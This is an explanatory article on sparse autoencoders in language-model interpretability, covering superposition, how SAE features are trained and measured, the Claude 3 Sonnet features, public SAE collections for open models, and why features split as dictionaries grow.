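# Do sparse-autoencoder features become more abstract in larger language models?

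## What is a sparse autoencoder feature, and when is it abstract?

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and predicts how it continues. Its developers can inspect every number and calculation inside it, but usually nobody can tell from these why it gave one answer rather than another. Mechanistic interpretability research tries to find out by breaking the network's internal activity into parts that people can understand. One of its main tools is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small additional network that rewrites the model's activity as a short list of "features". Many of these features respond to something people can name, such as legal language, Hebrew text or DNA sequences.

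Some features respond to a particular word or script. Others, which researchers call abstract, respond to one idea in several languages, or in pictures as well as in text. The question is whether larger language models have more abstract features, and whether that would make it easier for people to tell how these models compute and what they aim at. Some people hope so, because a person could then look for an idea such as deception by watching a few features, whatever words or language expressed it. *Decomposing language models into understandable components*, from Claude's developer Anthropic, expresses the hope that features will eventually let people monitor and steer a model from the inside.

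### Activations and superposition

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it computes a list of numbers for each token, called the token's activation at that layer. In a transformer, the standard design for language models, layers pass information to one another through the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) defines the residual stream as the sum of the outputs of all previous layers and the original embedding, which is the list of numbers that initially represents the token. Each layer takes this sum as input and adds its own output to it. An activation has hundreds of numbers in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

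Interpreting an activation one number at a time rarely works. Individual coordinates of the residual stream have no special status, because one could rotate the whole space, along with the matrices that read from it and write to it, and the model would behave identically. Neurons inside a layer are better candidates for having individual meanings, because the layer applies a nonlinear function to each one separately. But *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small one-layer model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to fetch a page) and Korean text. Someone who sees this neuron fire learns very little about the text. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic.

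Two hypotheses together explain why this happens. According to the linear representation hypothesis, a model represents each meaningful property of a text as a direction in the space of activations. If two properties are present with strengths $x_1$ and $x_2$, and their directions are $W_1$ and $W_2$, the activation is $x_1W_1 + x_2W_2$. According to the superposition hypothesis, the model stores more properties than the activation has dimensions. A space of $n$ dimensions can hold only $n$ directions at exact right angles, but the number of directions that are almost at right angles grows exponentially with $n$. Because these directions overlap slightly, the presence of one property makes others look faintly present too. This interference is a small problem if each property is rare, because two properties that interfere seldom occur together.

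In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) demonstrated superposition in very small networks. They gave a network five artificial properties to store in two dimensions. When the properties were common, the network stored the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When each property was absent 80% of the time, it stored four of them as two pairs of opposites. At 90%, it stored all five as a pentagon. The researchers thought it very unclear how much of this carries over to real networks, so superposition in large language models remains a hypothesis with good indirect support. Some of that support comes from simple counting. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) points out that if properties outnumber neurons, the properties can't each have their own neuron, so some neurons must be polysemantic.

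### How the autoencoder works

If the hypotheses hold, it should be possible to recover the directions from a large sample of activations. The version below is the one that Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, applied to Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. Let $\mathbf{x}$ be an activation, a list of $D$ numbers. The encoder computes a strength for each of $F$ features, where $F$ is usually much larger than $D$:

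$$s_i = \mathrm{ReLU}(\mathbf{e}_i \cdot \mathbf{x} + a_i)$$

Here $s_i$ is the strength of feature $i$, and $\mathbf{e}_i$ is a list of $D$ weights for that feature. The dot means that the encoder multiplies each weight by the matching entry of $\mathbf{x}$ and adds up the products. The number $a_i$ is a constant, and ReLU replaces a negative result with zero. The decoder then rebuilds the activation:

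$$\mathbf{r} = \mathbf{c} + s_1\mathbf{d}_1 + s_2\mathbf{d}_2 + \dots + s_F\mathbf{d}_F$$

The list $\mathbf{d}_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, again $D$ numbers long, and $\mathbf{c}$ is a fixed starting point. So the rebuilt activation $\mathbf{r}$ is the starting point plus the direction of every active feature, each multiplied by its strength. Training adjusts all the weights and constants to make the following loss as small as possible:

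$$\text{loss} = \text{average of } \Big( \|\mathbf{x}-\mathbf{r}\|^2 + \lambda\,\big(s_1\|\mathbf{d}_1\| + \dots + s_F\|\mathbf{d}_F\|\big) \Big)$$

The average runs over the activations in the training data, and the double bars stand for the length of a vector. The first term is the squared distance between the activation and its rebuilt version. The second is a penalty that grows with the total strength of the active features, and the constant $\lambda$ sets how much it counts. The penalty includes the length of each direction because otherwise training could lower it by making every strength tiny and every direction long, which would leave the rebuilt activation unchanged.

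This loss rewards good reconstruction from few features, whether or not those features mean anything. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, treats recovering the model's actual structure as a separate matter. An infinitely large dictionary that used a single feature for each activation could in theory reconstruct everything perfectly, as *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) notes, but it would explain nothing. Researchers have found that many features can be named, but they have to check this feature by feature.

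SAEs differ mainly in how they keep the number of active features low. An L1 penalty, the second term of the loss above, puts a cost on every unit of strength, which pushes most features to zero but also shrinks the ones that remain. TopK keeps the $K$ strongest features for each activation and sets all others to zero. JumpReLU learns a separate threshold for each feature and sets any strength below the threshold to zero. (A relative of the SAE, the transcoder, predicts a layer's output from its input.)

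Dictionary size, or width, is the number of features in the SAE, $F$. L0 is the average number of features active on a token. Reconstruction error is the part of the activation that the SAE fails to rebuild, $\mathbf{x}-\mathbf{r}$. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024), which presents a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, measures this error in two ways: the share of the variation in the activations that the SAE misses, and how much worse the model predicts text when the rebuilt activation replaces the original. SAEs that score similarly on the first measure can differ on the second. For a similar share of missed variation, errors in the residual stream harmed predictions more than errors in the output of a single sublayer, probably because everything later in the network depends on the residual stream.

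Since a dictionary can hold millions of features, a language model usually labels them. It reads the texts that activate a feature most and writes a short description, called the automatic label. To score the label, Karvonen and colleagues mix new texts that activate the feature with random ones, and have a language model use the label to guess which ones activate the feature. A label with a good score can still be wrong, and Lamsiyah and colleagues advise treating any label as a hypothesis about what the feature does.

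Karne (2026), in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, manually checked 60 cases where a feature fired on the English and Russian versions of a sentence but not the Serbian one. The label fit the feature's top texts at least partly in 92% of the cases, but the sentence contained the labeled concept in only 58%. In the rest, the feature was responding to something the label leaves out. One person judged this small sample, so the percentages are rough. Still, a tidy label like "border" or "ceremony" makes a feature look more like a clean concept than it may be.

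### Three meanings of "abstract"

Templeton and colleagues called their features highly abstract because the features activated for the same idea across languages, in images as well as text, and whether the reference to it was concrete or abstract. A feature can have one of these properties without the others.

A feature can still fire when the surface form of its input changes, such as when someone rewords a sentence, translates it, writes it in another script or replaces it with a picture of the same thing. Feature overlap is the fitting measure of this. It counts the features that fire on both of two inputs that share a meaning and little else.

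A feature that fires on "bank" in texts about either rivers or money follows a token, while one that fires on "bank", "lender" and "credit union" but not on riverbanks follows a concept. Overlap across languages cannot reliably separate the two cases, because a feature for the full stop at the end of a sentence would also fire on French or Russian translations without representing a concept. A more suitable test checks the feature's description against new texts, some of which express the concept in other words while others use the usual words without the concept. Lamsiyah and colleagues call the second group hard negatives. They consider a description well supported only once it has passed tests of this kind, and treat one that rests on a few chosen examples as weak evidence. Templeton and colleagues had a language model, Claude 3 Opus, rate on a scale from 0 to 3 how well the texts that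 activate a feature match its description. These ratings measure whether the concept is present when the feature fires, but not how often the feature fails to fire when the concept is present.

In the remaining sense, a feature is abstract if it fires both on instances of a thing and on discussions of it. *Scaling Monosemanticity* gives the example of a feature that fires on computer code with a security hole and on prose about security holes. A test for this kind of abstraction needs one set of texts that contain the thing without naming it, another set that discuss it, and controls with a similar topic and style. The feature should fire on both sets and not on the controls. This kind of abstraction limits a feature's use as an alarm, because a feature that fires on both lies and essays about lying cannot by itself distinguish them.

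### Measuring overlap

Of these measurements, overlap is the easiest to repeat across many models, because it requires no labels. Write $A$ for the set of features active on one text and $B$ for the set active on the other. Overlap, also called Jaccard similarity or intersection over union, is the number of features in both sets divided by the number in at least one:

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

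Say a text activates 50 features, its translation activates 40, and 30 of these are the same. Then 50 + 40 − 30 = 60 features are active on at least one of the texts, and the overlap is 30/60 = 0.5. Because the two texts activate different numbers of features, the overlap can't reach 1.0. The most it could be is 40/50 = 0.8, if all 40 of the translation's features were among the original's 50.

An overlap of 0.5 is high only if unrelated texts overlap much less. Suppose an unrelated text also activates 40 features. If it shares 28 of them with the first text, its overlap is 28/62, or about 0.45, and the translation's 0.5 is hardly evidence of abstraction. If it shares only 10, its overlap is 10/80, or about 0.13, and the translation's 0.5 is much stronger evidence.

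Chance alone would give far less overlap than either. Two random sets of 50 and 40 features from a dictionary of 16,384 would share about a tenth of a feature on average. Unrelated texts overlap because some features fire for reasons that have little to do with meaning, such as the text's language, the kind of prose, or a token's position in the text.

Karne built such baselines into *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*. Serbian is useful because its speakers write it in both Latin and Cyrillic letters, and a fixed rule converts one into the other, so the script can change while everything else stays the same. The test used 300 sentences and the SAEs for every layer of Gemma-3-27B, which has 27 billion parameters (the numbers set during training).

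| What differs between the two texts | Mean overlap |
|---|---|
| Script only (Serbian in Cyrillic and Latin letters) | 0.73 |
| Wording only (English sentence and English paraphrase) | 0.63 |
| Language, with the same script (Serbian and Russian) | 0.50 |
| Script, language and wording (English sentence and Russian paraphrase) | 0.39 |
| Script, language, wording and meaning (English sentence and unrelated Russian one) | 0.13 |

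The last two rows matter most. Around the middle of the model, a text activated about 22 features, so an overlap of 0.39 means roughly 12 shared features, compared with about 5 for an overlap of 0.13. Meaning alone therefore accounts for a good part of the active set, but so does surface form, since changing only the alphabet lowers overlap to 0.73.

The baseline can also change with model size. Karne's *One Language, Two Scripts* (2026) reports a smaller experiment, with 30 groups of sentences, on models from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Overlap between a Serbian sentence in one script and its paraphrase in the other stayed between 0.47 and 0.49 at every size, but overlap between unrelated Serbian sentences in the two scripts fell from about 0.42 to about 0.21. The margin over the baseline therefore grew from almost nothing to more than 0.25. Whether this is a gain in abstraction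 is debatable, because all of the change came from unrelated sentences having less in common.

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), a set of preliminary notes, also reports that translations share more features as the texts get longer. To test whether this was only an accumulation of stray features, the researchers compared the first and last sentences of English and French paragraphs. When the paragraphs were translations of each other, their last sentences overlapped more than their first, while in unrelated paragraphs the last sentences overlapped less. Stray features would not have raised one overlap and lowered the other, and the researchers concluded that the model builds a richer representation as it gets further into a text.

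The rule for counting active features matters at least as much. Karne counted the features active on the last token of each sentence. Using each feature's highest strength anywhere in the sentence instead pushed overlap close to 1.0, which removed the differences the test was meant to find. An overlap of 0.4 in one study and 0.6 in another may therefore reflect only different counting rules.

### A larger dictionary and a larger model

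"Scaling" can mean training an SAE with more features on the same model's activations, or moving to a larger model. Anthropic compares the number of features to a knob that sets the resolution at which people view the model. A larger model is a different network from a different training run, usually with longer activation vectors. *Gemma Scope* has SAEs of seven sizes, from 16,384 features to about a million, for one layer of the Gemma 2 model with about 2 billion parameters. It also has SAEs with 131,072 features for the models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. Only the comparison across models bears on whether larger models have more abstract features.

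Changing dictionary size along with model size spoils the comparison, because dictionary size alone affects overlap. When Karne replaced the dictionary of 16,384 features for Gemma-3-27B with one of about 262,000, overlap fell in every comparison, although the ranking of script, wording, language and meaning stayed the same. A study might naturally use the small dictionary for a small model and the large one for a large model, since a larger model presumably has more to describe. The larger dictionary would then lower overlap while the larger model might raise it, so the study could find no trend, or a decline, even if the features had become more abstract.

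*One Language, Two Scripts* avoids this by using a dictionary of 65,536 features for all five models. The comparison is still not perfectly fair, because the same number of features may capture a smaller share of what a larger model represents, and L0 and reconstruction error can still differ between models. Overlap at two model sizes is hard to interpret unless the study also reports the dictionary size, L0, reconstruction error and overlap of unrelated texts for both.

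## What did sparse autoencoders find in Claude 3 Sonnet and later large models?

In 2023, Bricken and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to find interpretable features in a transformer with a single layer and 512 neurons. The features reflected the limits of such a small model. Some did little more than make biology nouns more likely after the word "the" in texts about biology. It remained unclear whether the method would work on a model that people use. Training the autoencoders might cost too much, or large models might work too differently from small ones for the method to succeed.

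Templeton and colleagues applied sparse autoencoders to Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model. Anthropic published the study in May 2024 and posted it to the preprint server arXiv in May 2026, so the later date on some copies does not mean newer experiments.

### Three dictionaries for one layer

The researchers trained all their SAEs on the residual stream halfway through the model. Activation vectors there have fewer dimensions than those inside a layer's MLP, the sublayer that contains the neurons, so training takes less compute. And because the residual stream is a running sum of the layers' outputs, a feature that several layers build together should show up in one place. They also expected the middle of the model to contain abstract features. Because they trained SAEs only there, we can't tell from their results how common such features are at other depths.

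| Features in the dictionary | Share that never fired | Features that did fire |
|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | about 2% | about 1 million |
| 4,194,304 | about 35% | about 2.7 million |
| 33,554,432 | about 65% | about 12 million |

"Never fired" means the feature stayed at zero on a sample of 10 million tokens. A few may just be very rare, but the researchers thought better training would reduce their number. The largest dictionary has 32 times as many features as the smallest but only about 11 times as many working ones.

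In all three autoencoders, fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, and they accounted for at least 65% of the variation in the activations, leaving up to 35% as reconstruction error. The autoencoders' training data resembled the text that Claude had learned from, and included no images and no conversations in the format that Claude's users see.

### The Golden Gate Bridge feature

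One feature in the largest dictionary fires on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge. To check this label, the researchers had Claude 3 Opus rate about 1,000 of the feature's activations on their scale from 0 to 3. A score of 3 meant the label cleanly identified the text where the feature fired, and 0 meant the label was irrelevant to the whole passage. Scores of 1 and 2 covered looser connections, such as a related passage where the feature fired in the wrong spot. The researchers checked some of the ratings by hand.

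The label fit very well where the feature fired strongly. At lower strengths, the feature also fired on other San Francisco landmarks, similar bridges and monuments. Templeton and colleagues suggest that the strength might reflect how confident the model is that the text is about the bridge, that the SAE might have separated neighboring concepts badly, or that the label might be slightly wrong. They did not determine which explanation was correct, though they had seen that setting weak activations to zero can make features more specific without adding much reconstruction error.

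The researchers found it much harder to measure how often the Golden Gate Bridge feature is inactive on texts about the bridge, because that requires an unbiased set of such texts. As a basic check, they took the first sentence of Wikipedia's article on the bridge in several languages, including Chinese, Korean, Russian and Greek, and removed any English in parentheses. In every language, this feature was the most active on average. It is also active on photographs of the bridge. The feature therefore doesn't depend on the English name or the Latin alphabet, but this is only one feature, tested on one kind of sentence.

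The Golden Gate Bridge feature is also active alongside other related features. On the word "Bridge" in "The Golden Gate Bridge", the five most active features include one for the word "bridge" in several languages, one for words in phrases with "Golden Gate", and one for landmarks such as Machu Picchu and Times Square. The model's activation for this one token therefore represents the word, the phrase, the object and the category at once. Finding an abstract feature in a model does not mean that the model no longer represents the specific words.

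In the steering test, the researchers held the feature at ten times its highest observed strength, on a prompt where it would normally be inactive. Claude began to describe itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. This is good evidence for the label, which the researchers had based only on the texts that activate the feature. It is weaker evidence about what the feature normally does, because the feature would not normally get anywhere near that strength.

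### The code-error feature

The Golden Gate Bridge is a single object with a name, so recognizing it in Greek is a fairly modest kind of abstraction. Errors in computer code are a harder case because they have no vocabulary in common. The researchers looked for features that fire on programs and found one, in the smallest dictionary, that fired on a misspelled variable ("rihgt" for "right") in a Python function for adding two numbers. They then varied the example:

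| Text | Did the feature fire? |
|---|---|
| The same misspelling in the programming languages C and Scheme | Yes |
| The same misspelling in walking directions written in English | No |
| Python code that divides by zero | Yes |
| Python code that asks for a word to be repeated −1 times | Yes |

The walking directions are the most informative row because they contain the same typo outside code, and the feature did not fire on them, as a feature for typos would have. In the training data, the feature also fired on programs that add text to a number or assert that 1 equals 2. Templeton and colleagues concluded that it represents a broad variety of coding errors. They did not think it covers all of them, and suspected that many other features represent particular kinds of error.

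Steering the feature changed the output as expected. With the feature at three times its maximum, Claude read correct code and predicted an error message. At minus five times its maximum, Claude predicted the result that the faulty code would have given without the bug. When the researchers also added Python's input symbol (`>>>`), Claude rewrote the function with the spelling corrected. They warn that this result depends on the details of the prompt.

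Another feature responds to functions that perform addition. It fires on the name "bar" if the program defines "bar" as adding two numbers, but not if "bar" multiplies them. It also fires if "bar" only calls a second function that does the adding. When the researchers set this feature to five times its maximum activation, Claude said that a function multiplying 1 by 2 returns 3 and explained that the function computes a sum.

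Other code features were much narrower. Features for elements of Python syntax also activated to some extent on Java, a related language, but not on Haskell, a more distant one. The researchers suspected that more abstract features span more programming languages, but the code-error feature was the only concrete example they had found.

### How typical are these features?

Templeton and colleagues picked the Golden Gate Bridge feature and three others because their meanings were straightforward, and say that these four don't represent the whole dictionary. They found many of the other features they display by giving the model a text on some topic and looking at which features fired. Often they used several such texts and threw out any feature that also fired on contrasting ones. They needed this filter because the most active features on a text often concern syntax, punctuation or particular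 words. A search that discards those features would return abstract ones even if they were rare, so its results don't show how common abstract features are in the dictionary.

One example shows both kinds. The researchers had Claude continue a text in which John says he wants to be alone right now, followed by "John feels". They estimated how much each active feature contributed to the answer "sad" over "happy". The two features with the largest effect were for wanting to be alone and for sadness. But two of the three that fired most strongly, excluding those for the start of the text, were for "be" in phrases like "want to be" and for the word "alone". Ranking features by how strongly they fired would therefore have given a more literal picture of the model than ranking them by their effect on the answer.

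The study does include a random sample of 100 features and 100 neurons. Claude 3 Opus wrote a description of each, then used the descriptions to predict where each would fire in new text. The predictions were significantly better for the features. The researchers also looked for neurons that matched the features. For 82% of the features they sampled from the smallest dictionary, no neuron in any earlier layer had a correlation above 0.3 with the feature. The typical feature is thus easier to describe than the typical neuron and usually isn't a copy of one, but neither test measures abstraction. A feature that fires on the word "alone" would probably score higher on the first test than a feature for loneliness, because it is easier to describe.

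### Limitations that the researchers acknowledge

The dictionaries are far from complete. Claude could list all the boroughs of London, but the researchers found features for only about 60% of them, even in the largest dictionary. They think the full set of features may be orders of magnitude larger than what they found, and that finding every feature in every layer with their method would take much more computing power than training Claude did. It is also unclear what counts as a single feature, since one San Francisco feature in the smallest dictionary corresponds to eleven narrower ones in the largest.

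They also had no direct way to tell whether a dictionary was good. Nobody knows which balance between reconstruction and sparsity makes features easiest to understand. One feature may also span several layers, in which case the residual stream at the middle layer contains only the part that earlier layers have written.

Even a complete list of features would not explain how the model computes with them. Researchers would also need to understand the attention sublayers, which move information between tokens and may have a superposition problem of their own. Templeton and colleagues found features for deception and flattery, but they point out that a model can have a feature for deception without deceiving anyone, and say they have not shown that any feature is useful for safety.

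### Dictionaries for open models

Outside researchers cannot repeat these tests because Anthropic has not released Claude 3 Sonnet or the sparse autoencoders trained on it. Anthropic has also not disclosed the model's size. Independent researchers rely on models that anyone can download. In 2024, for example, Lieberum and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on all layers of the 2 and 9 billion parameter versions of Gemma 2, and on some layers of the 27 billion parameter version.

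*Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) did the same for all five sizes of Gemma 3, this time without gaps. According to Google DeepMind's public announcement, also titled *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), the team stored about 110 petabytes of data and trained more than a trillion parameters in total. Llama Scope, a set of 256 SAEs from another group, covers a single model from Meta. *Qwen-Scope* (2026), from the developers of the Qwen models, covers seven models in two generations.

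| Models | Parameters | Activations covered | Features per dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million, 1, 4, 12 and 27 billion | Residual stream and sublayer outputs, every layer | 16,384 and 262,144; up to about a million at four layers |
| Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | Residual stream and sublayer outputs, every layer | 32,768 and 131,072 |
| Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 | 1.7 to 35 billion | Residual stream, every layer | 32,768 to 131,072 |

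The Gemma 3 dictionaries are the most useful of these for comparing model sizes. McDougall and colleagues trained the same dictionary sizes for all five models and aimed for the same L0 values, 10 and 100 at every layer. The four layers with the widest choice of dictionaries are at roughly the same relative depths in each model. McDougall and colleagues also released a version of every dictionary for the chat model and trained transcoders alongside the SAEs.

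The Qwen dictionaries are harder to compare. For five of the seven models, the developers made the dictionary 16 times as large as the activation is long, so dictionary size increases with model size, from 32,768 features for the smallest model to 81,920 for the 27-billion-parameter model. The 27-billion-parameter model is also the only one trained to follow instructions. The other two models, with 30 and 35 billion parameters, are mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. They allow a better comparison. The 30-billion-parameter model and the 1.7-billion-parameter model from the same generation have activations of the same length and dictionaries with 32,768 features, 50 of them active per token. But the two models still differ in architecture as well as size.

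Details of training can also make results hard to compare. The Qwen developers left out activations of extreme length, which occurred mostly in the 1.7- and 8-billion-parameter models. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) notes that the developers did not specify the exact cutoff, so others cannot reproduce their reconstruction figures precisely. It also measured the effect of L0 alone. At one layer of the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model, a dictionary of 16,384 features missed about 23% of the variation with 38 features active and about 19% with 76 active.

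*Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) fills some of the gaps for Qwen3 by adding dictionaries for the instruction-trained models and for the sublayer outputs, and by using a public dataset instead of the developer's private one. Google DeepMind may not keep releasing new collections, because its team wrote in *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* that it has made fundamental research on SAEs a lower priority.

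### The largest models with public dictionaries

As of late 2026, the largest model with a dictionary that anyone can download appears to be DeepSeek R1, which has 671 billion parameters. The interpretability company Goodfire presented two SAEs for it in *Under the Hood of a Reasoning Model* (2025). Both describe layer 37, and one was trained on general reasoning texts and the other on mathematics, according to their download page, *DeepSeek R1 SAE l37*. Goodfire had earlier trained an SAE for an intermediate layer of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 (Goodfire, 2024). It later released that SAE, along with one for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, in *Announcing Open-Source SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B*.

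Goodfire's *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* describes an SAE for one layer of Kimi K2 Thinking, which has about a trillion parameters. The company collected 3 billion activations for the SAE in one night, about 33 terabytes after compression, and could use its features to steer the model in the middle of its reasoning. The post doesn't announce a release of the SAE. It suggests that the doubt in 2023 about whether anyone could afford to train SAEs on the largest models no longer applies to a single layer.

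R1 writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers, and some of its features relate to that process, including one kind that fires when the model abandons a line of reasoning and tries another. Steering also worked differently than in other models Goodfire had studied. It failed when applied from the first token of the reasoning and worked only after R1 had written a stock opening such as "Okay, so the user has asked a question about". When Goodfire pushed some features too far, R1 first returned to its normal behavior and became incoherent only at still higher strengths. Goodfire had not studied either effect systematically, and attributes both to R1's training as a reasoning model rather than to its size.

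### Why one model cannot show a trend

The Claude 3 Sonnet study shows that at least one large model has features that respond to the same meaning across very different texts. The study's selective search could make such features look more common than they are, but it could not produce a feature that fires on a misspelled variable in Scheme and not on the same misspelling in English prose.

Determining whether larger models have more of these features requires comparing at least two models. The one-layer model from 2023 had much shallower features than Claude 3 Sonnet, but any of three differences besides size could account for the contrast. Claude 3 Sonnet has many layers, while a one-layer model cannot build a complicated concept out of simpler ones computed by an earlier layer. Bricken and colleagues also trained their SAE on the layer's neurons instead of the residual stream. And Templeton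 and colleagues looked for sophisticated features because they expected a larger model to have them. Comparing the three dictionaries for Claude does not show the effect of model size either, because they describe the same model in more or less detail.

A fair test would run the same texts through several sizes of one model family, using matched dictionaries at similar relative depths. It would count every feature that fires, or a random sample of them, not only the ones someone found interesting. The Gemma 3 dictionaries make this possible from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, a hundredfold range. For much larger models, the public dictionaries cover only about one layer per model, and those models differ in much more than size.

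## Why do features split when the dictionary grows?

In the smallest of the three dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet, Templeton and colleagues found one feature for San Francisco. The middle dictionary has two and the largest has eleven, each pointing in a direction close to the original but firing on something more specific. Bricken and colleagues had already seen this pattern, called feature splitting, in their one-layer model. One of its features fired on base64, a way of writing binary data as ordinary characters. In a larger dictionary, it became three features: one for letters in base64, one for digits, and one for base64 that encodes plain text.

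Claude itself was the same each time, so its representation of San Francisco did not change while the features became narrower.

### What the training loss gains

An invented example shows why training favors the narrow features. Suppose Claude's activation on a text about Alcatraz is the sum of a San Francisco direction and a direction for what is specific to Alcatraz. On a text about the Presidio, a park in the same city, it is the sum of the San Francisco direction and a Presidio direction. Suppose also that all three directions have length 1 and are at right angles to each other, and that the two kinds of text are equally common.

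| Features available for these texts | Squared error | Total strength | Features active per text |
|---|---|---|---|
| One: San Francisco in general | 0.5 | 1.22 | 1 |
| Two: Alcatraz and the Presidio, each with the city built in | 0 | 1.41 | 1 |
| Three: the city, and what is particular to each place | 0 | 2 | 2 |

The loss is the error plus λ times the total strength. A single feature does best by pointing at the average of the two activations, which gets the city right and each place half right. Replacing it with two narrow features removes the error and raises the total strength by only 0.19, which is a good trade unless the penalty is very heavy. (The table ignores the slight shrinking of strengths that the penalty also causes.)

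The third row has a higher penalty on feature strength and no lower error, though it looks the most natural to a person because it keeps a general San Francisco feature. Two separate features of strength 1 have a total strength of 2, while one feature pointing along their sum needs a strength of only √2, about 1.41. So the general feature disappears even if the dictionary has room for it. A TopK dictionary doesn't penalize strength, but using one feature instead of two frees a slot for something else in the text.

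Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, proves a general version of this for dictionaries with the strength penalty. If one feature fires only when another is active, as "labrador" would with "dog", an optimal dictionary cannot contain both unless they point in the same direction. Splitting "dog" into breeds solves the problem because the breeds never fire together. Dorrell then checked an SAE for GPT-2 small, an OpenAI model from 2019. Among about 3,700 features, no pair broke the rule on the kind of text used to train the SAE, but some did on French and German Wikipedia and on computer code. One feature for French loanwords fired so widely on French text that it was active whenever a certain grammatical feature was. How narrow a feature looks therefore depends partly on the text run through the SAE.

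The same argument applies beyond eleven features. Whenever two features are active on a token, a new feature that points straight at that activation could give the same reconstruction with less total strength. Dorrell shows that with no limit on dictionary size, an optimal dictionary could have one feature for every activation in the data. It could have fewer only where several activations lie in the same direction from the starting point, or so close to that point that they need no feature. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes a case in which a random dictionary of 1,000 features gets a lower loss than the best possible dictionary of two. The proofs concern an idealized SAE whose encoder always finds the best strengths, so real SAEs may not follow them exactly.

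Splitting may also explain why Karne found less overlap between texts when the dictionary was larger. Two texts that used to share a broad feature may now each activate a different narrow one.

### Splits and additions

Larger dictionaries also contain features for things that the smaller ones missed. Templeton and colleagues found a group of earthquake features in Claude's two larger dictionaries. None of the nearest features in the smallest dictionary had anything to do with earthquakes, so the earthquake features can't be pieces of a broader feature there.

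They found this by looking through a neighborhood of features. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) developed a systematic test called stitching in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*. A researcher copies one feature from a large dictionary into a small one and measures how the reconstruction error changes. If the error falls, the feature supplies information that the small dictionary lacked. If it rises, the small dictionary already had that information, and the reconstruction now includes it twice. For example, the error would rise if a researcher added an Alcatraz feature that also encodes San Francisco to a dictionary that already has a San Francisco feature.

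Testing every combination would take too long, so Leask and colleagues used a shortcut based on cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. In GPT-2 small, adding a feature to the smaller dictionary tended to lower the error if its similarity to every feature already there was below 0.7, and to raise the error otherwise. By this rule, 657 of the features in a 1,536-feature dictionary were new compared with a 768-feature one. Adding all of them to the smaller dictionary cut its error by almost 10%. Dictionaries of the same size matched on 94% of their features, so different training runs alone would not produce so many unmatched ones.

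One of the 657 features fires on the phrase "make sure". The most similar features in the smaller dictionary have a similarity to it of only about 0.3. On inputs where this feature fires, the smaller dictionary's error was 0.59 higher than on other inputs, while the larger dictionary's was 0.29 higher. The same pattern held on average for all 657, which is good evidence that the smaller dictionary was missing something and had not merely described it too coarsely.

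The researchers then swapped the remaining features in groups, replacing broad ones with related ones from the larger dictionary. This lowered the average number of active features, as expected if each feature in the larger dictionary captures more. Stitching also worked between dictionaries of 16,384 and 32,768 features for the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model, but with a cutoff of 0.4. Because the researchers chose both cutoffs after looking at the data, the share of new features is less certain than the finding that both kinds exist.

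Some features in the larger dictionaries resembled several features in the smaller one. Leask and colleagues explain this with colored shapes. A small dictionary could represent three colors and three shapes with six features, two of which would be active for a blue square. A larger one could have nine features, one for each combination, and represent the blue square with a single feature. This would make the representation sparser without adding information.

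To look for features that combine simpler parts, researchers trained a second SAE, called a meta-SAE, on the directions of the first one's features. It rebuilt the 49,152 directions in a GPT-2 dictionary from 2,304 parts, using about four for each direction. The Albert Einstein feature included parts for scientists, famous people, astronomy, German things and words beginning with a capital E. The rugby feature split into parts for sport, sports leagues, Ireland and words beginning with R. A feature that seems to stand for a single idea can therefore also partly encode spelling.

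In a test of whether the parts make sense, a language model had to pick the right feature out of five using only the parts' descriptions. It succeeded 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The parts also resembled the features of an ordinary SAE about the same size as the meta-SAE. But they accounted for only about 55% of the variation in the directions, so much of what distinguishes Einstein from other famous German scientists may lie in the rest. A meta-SAE is also trained with the same kind of loss as an ordinary SAE, so its parts may be no more basic than the features it takes apart.

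Leask and colleagues conclude that no dictionary size yields a unique and complete list of indivisible features, and recommend choosing a size to suit the task. They studied two fairly small models, and none of their dictionaries was close in size to Claude's.

### When a concept is a curve

Some concepts can't be described by a single direction that varies only in strength. The days of the week, for example, form a loop in activation space, with Sunday next to Monday, and a loop needs at least two dimensions. Researchers call such curved shapes feature manifolds. An SAE can represent the loop with a few features that together span its plane, or with many features that each fire on a short stretch of it.

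Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained SAEs on points around a circle. The loss kept falling slightly as they added features, and the circle could take dozens before the gains ran out. In a real dictionary, these features would compete with features for other concepts. If concept $i$ appears in a share $p_i$ of the data and has $n_i$ features, training has to divide the available features so as to minimize

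$$p_1L_1(n_1) + p_2L_2(n_2) + p_3L_3(n_3) + \dots$$

where $L_i(n_i)$ is the loss that remains on concept $i$. For a concept that is a single direction, the first feature brings all the gain and a second brings none. For a curve, each additional feature may bring a little more. If the curve is common enough, those small gains can outweigh the gain from describing a rare concept for the first time.

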